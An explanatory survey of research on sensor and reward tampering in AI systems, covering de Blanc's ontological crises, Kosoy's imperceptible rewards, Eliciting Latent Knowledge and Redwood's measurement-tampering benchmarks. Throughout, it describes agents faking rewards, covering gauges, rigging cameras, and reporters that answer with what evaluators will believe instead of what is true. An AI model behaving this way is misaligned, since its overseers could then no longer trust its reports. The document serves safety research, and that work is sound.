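Arbital proposes a toy version of the problem. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ = 1 means there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complex observation S, such as a video, and a simple reward R. At first the designer restricts the agent's actions so that some hidden variables stay at zero. While the restriction holds, R = E₁. Once the designer lifts it, the agent can change those variables too, and some of their values produce a reward without an apricot and with less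 effort. A solution is a training method that makes the agent keep pursuing E₁ and get better at it as its range of actions grows.

No part of S may have an unbreakable link to E₁, because an agent could then appear to solve the problem by pursuing only that part of its observations.

One approach is to identify E₁ as a cause of the observations while the agent is passive, then define the goal over that cause. Another is to train the agent not to tamper. The designer gives it new ways to fake the reward, marks each fake with an extra signal, then switches the signal off and tests whether the agent avoids fakes it has not seen before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment in the article, expects the causal approach to work better if someone other than the agent interferes with the button, since an agent that has only learned not to tamper may have learned nothing about apricots.

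### When the data cannot choose

Suppose v and w are two yes-or-no functions of the model's state, and the designer wants the learner to pick v. The designer supplies a set D of labelled situations. If v and w give the same answer in every situation in D, they fit the labels equally well, whatever the labels are. For a learner that starts with probabilities P(v) and P(w) for the two candidates and applies Bayes' rule,

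P(v | D) / P(w | D) = P(v) / P(w).

Adding a million situations in which v and w agree would not change this ratio. If the learner picks v, the reason is something other than the data, such as a bias toward simpler functions.

Let v be "the tank is under pressure" and w be "the gauge gives an alarm". With the ordinary gauge, v and w disagree for 95 of every 1,000 tanks (5 missed dangers and 90 false alarms). If an engineer labels the tanks by reading the gauge, w fits every label and v fits only 90.5 percent of them, so a good learner will pick w. If the labels come from a separate, accurate pressure test, v fits perfectly. The chance that 50 randomly chosen tanks include no disagreement is 0.905⁵⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so a modest number of independent tests is enough to distinguish v from w.

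A more accurate gauge makes the choice harder. If the gauge errs only when covered, and nobody covers it during training, then v and w agree on every training tank. To separate them, the designer has to fill some tanks, cover their gauges and label them "under pressure". This rules out w, but not "the gauge would give an alarm if someone removed the cover", which would still differ from the pressure if the robot later cut the gauge's wire.

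In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski discusses the limits of such extra examples, using a system that learns to build bridges. A video of bridge-building would fool a classifier that judges camera images, and no list of negative examples covers every such trick. Demski then considers a classifier that takes the learned model's state as input instead of the images. A plan to play a video involves no bridge in the model, so this classifier could reject the plan for the right reason even if no training example resembled it.

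The model also represents the people who label the examples, so labels meant to pick out "there is pressure" could instead pick out "the tester recorded pressure". The second variable always fits the labels at least as well as the first, and a single labelling error makes it fit better. If the pressure test is wrong for 1 tank in 100, "there is pressure" fits 99 percent of the labels and "the tester recorded pressure" fits all of them. More negative examples cannot rule out the second variable, because the designer would need an example that the tester labels as both positive and negative.

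Demski suggests asking people about made-up situations, including worlds in which nobody evaluates anything. For the tank, the designer could describe a full tank in a factory that no tester has visited. The right answer is "under pressure", although no tester recorded it. This separates the two candidates, but the designer must first understand the model well enough to describe situations in its terms.

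Watching the robot may not reveal which variable it has learned, either. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* notes that an agent unaware that it can fool its sensors behaves the same whether its objective concerns the environment or its observations. The robot could therefore pass every test until it discovers the cover.

### When a new model replaces the old one

Even if the designer finds the right variable, the robot may later learn a better model that has no such variable. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms may no longer be clearly defined, and the goal would then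 lose its meaning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists such crises among the open problems for agents that are part of the world they model.

De Blanc proposes a translation for models with finitely many states. A map φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to. To choose φ, a program also looks for a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both maps to meet two conditions. Translating a state, predicting the result of an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly, and the two models should predict similar observations.

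In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs of the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second and fourth cells with the old second and third, and the new middle cell about equally with both of the old inner cells. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

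A safety requirement about the inner cells would transfer less well. If the old third cell was unsafe, an agent that knows it is in the new middle cell has to treat that cell as 49.6 percent likely to be unsafe. No sensor can lower this figure, because the uncertainty is about what the requirement means. A belief limit would forbid the cell permanently, even if it is safe. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is computationally infeasible for large models.

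Demski's classifier suggests handling a crisis another way, by keeping the original examples and retraining the classifier on the new model's states. Those examples then limit how well the new classifier can pick out the variable.

Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people state what they want in terms of hidden variables in their own model of the world, such as whether a distant stranger is happy. They care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates. The problem is to identify which variables in the world, or in an AI system's model, correspond to those in the person's model. Sometimes none do, even in a better model, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

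A designer must therefore choose between a system that uses the person's model, which may predict badly, and one that uses a better model but may have no definition of what the person cares about. Wentworth sees some hope, because "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien with a very different model could recognise as useful for prediction. "Under pressure" is probably more like "tree" than like "ghost", because pressure affects gauges, valves and the walls of the tank.

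*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this intuition with necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that a hidden variable in one model can be translated into another model that makes the same predictions. Roughly, the variable must account for all the correlation between different parts of the world, and it must still be recoverable if any one of those parts is lost. The pressure in a tank with one noisy gauge fails the second condition. If the tank had a hundred gauges with independent errors, the pressure would come close to meeting both, because it explains why the readings agree and any 99 of them reveal it almost exactly. The conditions guarantee only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it.

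### Objectives the agent never perceives

Another way to keep an objective meaningful when the model changes is to define it without using the model's states. Kosoy does this in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, which studies agents that never receive their reward as a signal.

Some such objectives are impossible to learn. Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which earns a reward in every round, and it always receives the same observation. It can never find out which action earns the reward. If both are equally likely to, every policy earns half the possible reward on average. Kosoy compares this to valuing a being whose existence has no observable effects.

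Kosoy excludes these cases by replacing a model's states with "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies the probability of every future observation for every course of action the agent might take. Two situations that no experiment could distinguish therefore count as the same state. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous and give a mixture of states the average of their rewards.

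Kosoy proves that for every instrumental reward function there is an experiment, certain to end, whose results the agent can score so that the average score equals the reward of the state at the start. The converse also holds. For the tank, the experiment can be a single reading of the ordinary gauge. Score an alarm as 18/17 and "clear" as −2/17. The average score is then

- 0.95 × 18/17 − 0.05 × 2/17 = 1 for a pressurised tank;
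- 0.10 × 18/17 − 0.90 × 2/17 = 0 for an unpressurised one.

The robot can therefore estimate how many pressurised tanks there are without bias, even though it never knows the pressure of any particular tank.

The experiment may also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines a machine that pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so ruins the paperclips. It has to learn from occasional looks and then make paperclips with the shutter closed, when it cannot see the result.

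These results show which objectives an agent can learn about, but not which one is right. If the robot covers the gauge, every tank scores −2/17, which is better than the average for a harmless tank. "What the gauge would read now" is a legitimate instrumental reward function, but a robot that minimised it would fit the cover. The designer has to specify an experiment that begins by removing any cover, and so must again anticipate how the robot could interfere.

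Kosoy also proves a bound on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, for an agent that observes the full state but does not know what it signifies. For example, a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. The proof assumes that no mistake is irreversible. Opening a pressurised tank may well be irreversible, so the bound does not cover the accidents that a safety requirement is meant to prevent. Kosoy suggests adding an adviser who knows which actions are safe, but leaves the proof to later work. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) also studies agents that cannot always observe their reward.

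### The diamond in the vault

A designer could train a model to answer questions about what it represents, instead of searching it for the right variable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted videos look best to people. Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, although the video does not show it.

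Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra output connected to the predictor's internal calculations, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They assume for simplicity that the predictor and the people each use a network of variables linked by probabilities, but not the same network. Two kinds of reporter can then emerge:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's own variables and converts them into human terms.
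- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If people can answer every training question correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training, and the identification argument applies. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. For a full tank with a covered gauge, the direct translator answers that there is pressure, and the human simulator answers that there is none. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better, for the same reason that "the tester recorded pressure" does.

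### Training strategies and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a plausible case in which it would produce a bad reporter. The first four strategies below change the training data, and the rest penalise some feature of the reporter:

| Strategy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Train on questions that people can answer with confidence | The human simulator gives the same answers |
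| Have a person devise tampering that fools others, and label the result | The reporter makes the best possible inferences with human concepts, so it detects the person's tricks but not the AI system's |
| Use AI assistants to improve human understanding first | Training a network may produce some knowledge more cheaply than any process that people can follow |
| Have people adopt the most predictive model that training can find | That model may have no variable for "diamond", so people cannot use it to label anything |
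| Penalise complexity | If the predictor is large enough, translating from it is more complex than simulating a person |
| Penalise computing time | Simulating a person may be quick enough to win |
| Penalise the use of variables that the predictor computes late | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A human simulator can check for its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
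| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across cases | The reporter may give false answers that are consistent |

The second strategy shows why better-designed training data may not be enough. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The vault's operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would give the wrong answer, so training would eliminate it. But a reporter that checks all 100 flaws would pass, and it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

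Penalizing reporters that depend on late variables can favor one that reports what people will believe over one that reports what happens to the diamond. The penalty has a reasonable basis, because the predictor computes the predicted video last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and only later decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is. A reporter that stops at the earliest opportunity will answer that the diamond is safe, even if the robber later steals it.

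Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works however training shapes the model, so their counterexamples show only that a strategy could fail. They do not estimate how often each one would fail in practice. They consider the penalty on computing time more promising than the earlier strategies because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

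### Tests of tampering detection

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was an early attempt to measure progress. It introduced four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements always match the truth in trusted examples, but in untrusted ones they may all be positive even though the outcome did not occur, which the researchers call a fake positive. A detector has to tell fake positives from real ones without receiving the true labels for untrusted examples.

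One set uses short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" change the contents of a vault that starts with a diamond. The programs measure the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains, and other code has altered the shine measurement and the description.

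On the trusted examples, "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" always agree, so those examples cannot be used to tell the two apart. The most consistently useful technique used cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tampered with some of them but not all. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell the inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. They hoped that successful tampering would leave similar traces. For a tank with three gauges, this would be like learning to recognize a covered gauge from attempts that covered only two of the three.

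The score was the probability that a detector ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. On stories about an AI system that must make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the classifier for inconsistent measurements did best but scored far below one trained on the true labels. Some detectors trained only on trusted stories scored below 0.5, which means they ranked the fake above the real positive more often than not. On a set of computer programs with test cases, the simple baselines beat the new techniques. That set contained no failed tampering that left strong evidence.

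The language models in these experiments had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence about current systems, which can devise their own ways to cheat.

### What feedback alone can achieve

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the theoretical obstacle precise, using the same kind of causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used for tampering. In the paper, a variable is latent if the developers cannot observe it. The training score cannot depend directly on such a variable, so the diagram has no arrow from the variable to the score. An agent is honest if it reports its own beliefs, and robustly capable if it chooses the best policy after any change in the environment.

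Their example is a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the developers check the answers against another station, a robustly capable program will stop relying on the jammed gauge and infer the wind from other measurements. But no station measures sunshine, so the developers have nothing to check answers about it against.

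Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that predicts how the developers will evaluate its answers can be just as capable as an honest one, so a strategy that does not distinguish between capable agents may produce either. This result extends the identification argument from a single pair of variables to whole training strategies.

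The theorem shows only that strategies that depend on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent. Such a strategy could still produce honest agents most of the time. The theorem also does not cover strategies that examine the agent's internal calculations, as several of the penalties in the table do.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes making honest generalisation more likely by training a language model to satisfy a range of evaluators, from poorly informed to well informed, and telling it which kind applies. In deployment, the model is then asked for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The case for this rests partly on earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that their internal activations contain information about what is true.

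Varying the evaluator during training supplies some of the missing data, because a model that always simulated the same evaluator would fail in training. But no evaluator in training is ideal. "What is true" and "what the best available evaluator would accept" can agree at every level the designers can test, and the model's answer for the ideal evaluator then depends on how it happens to extrapolate.
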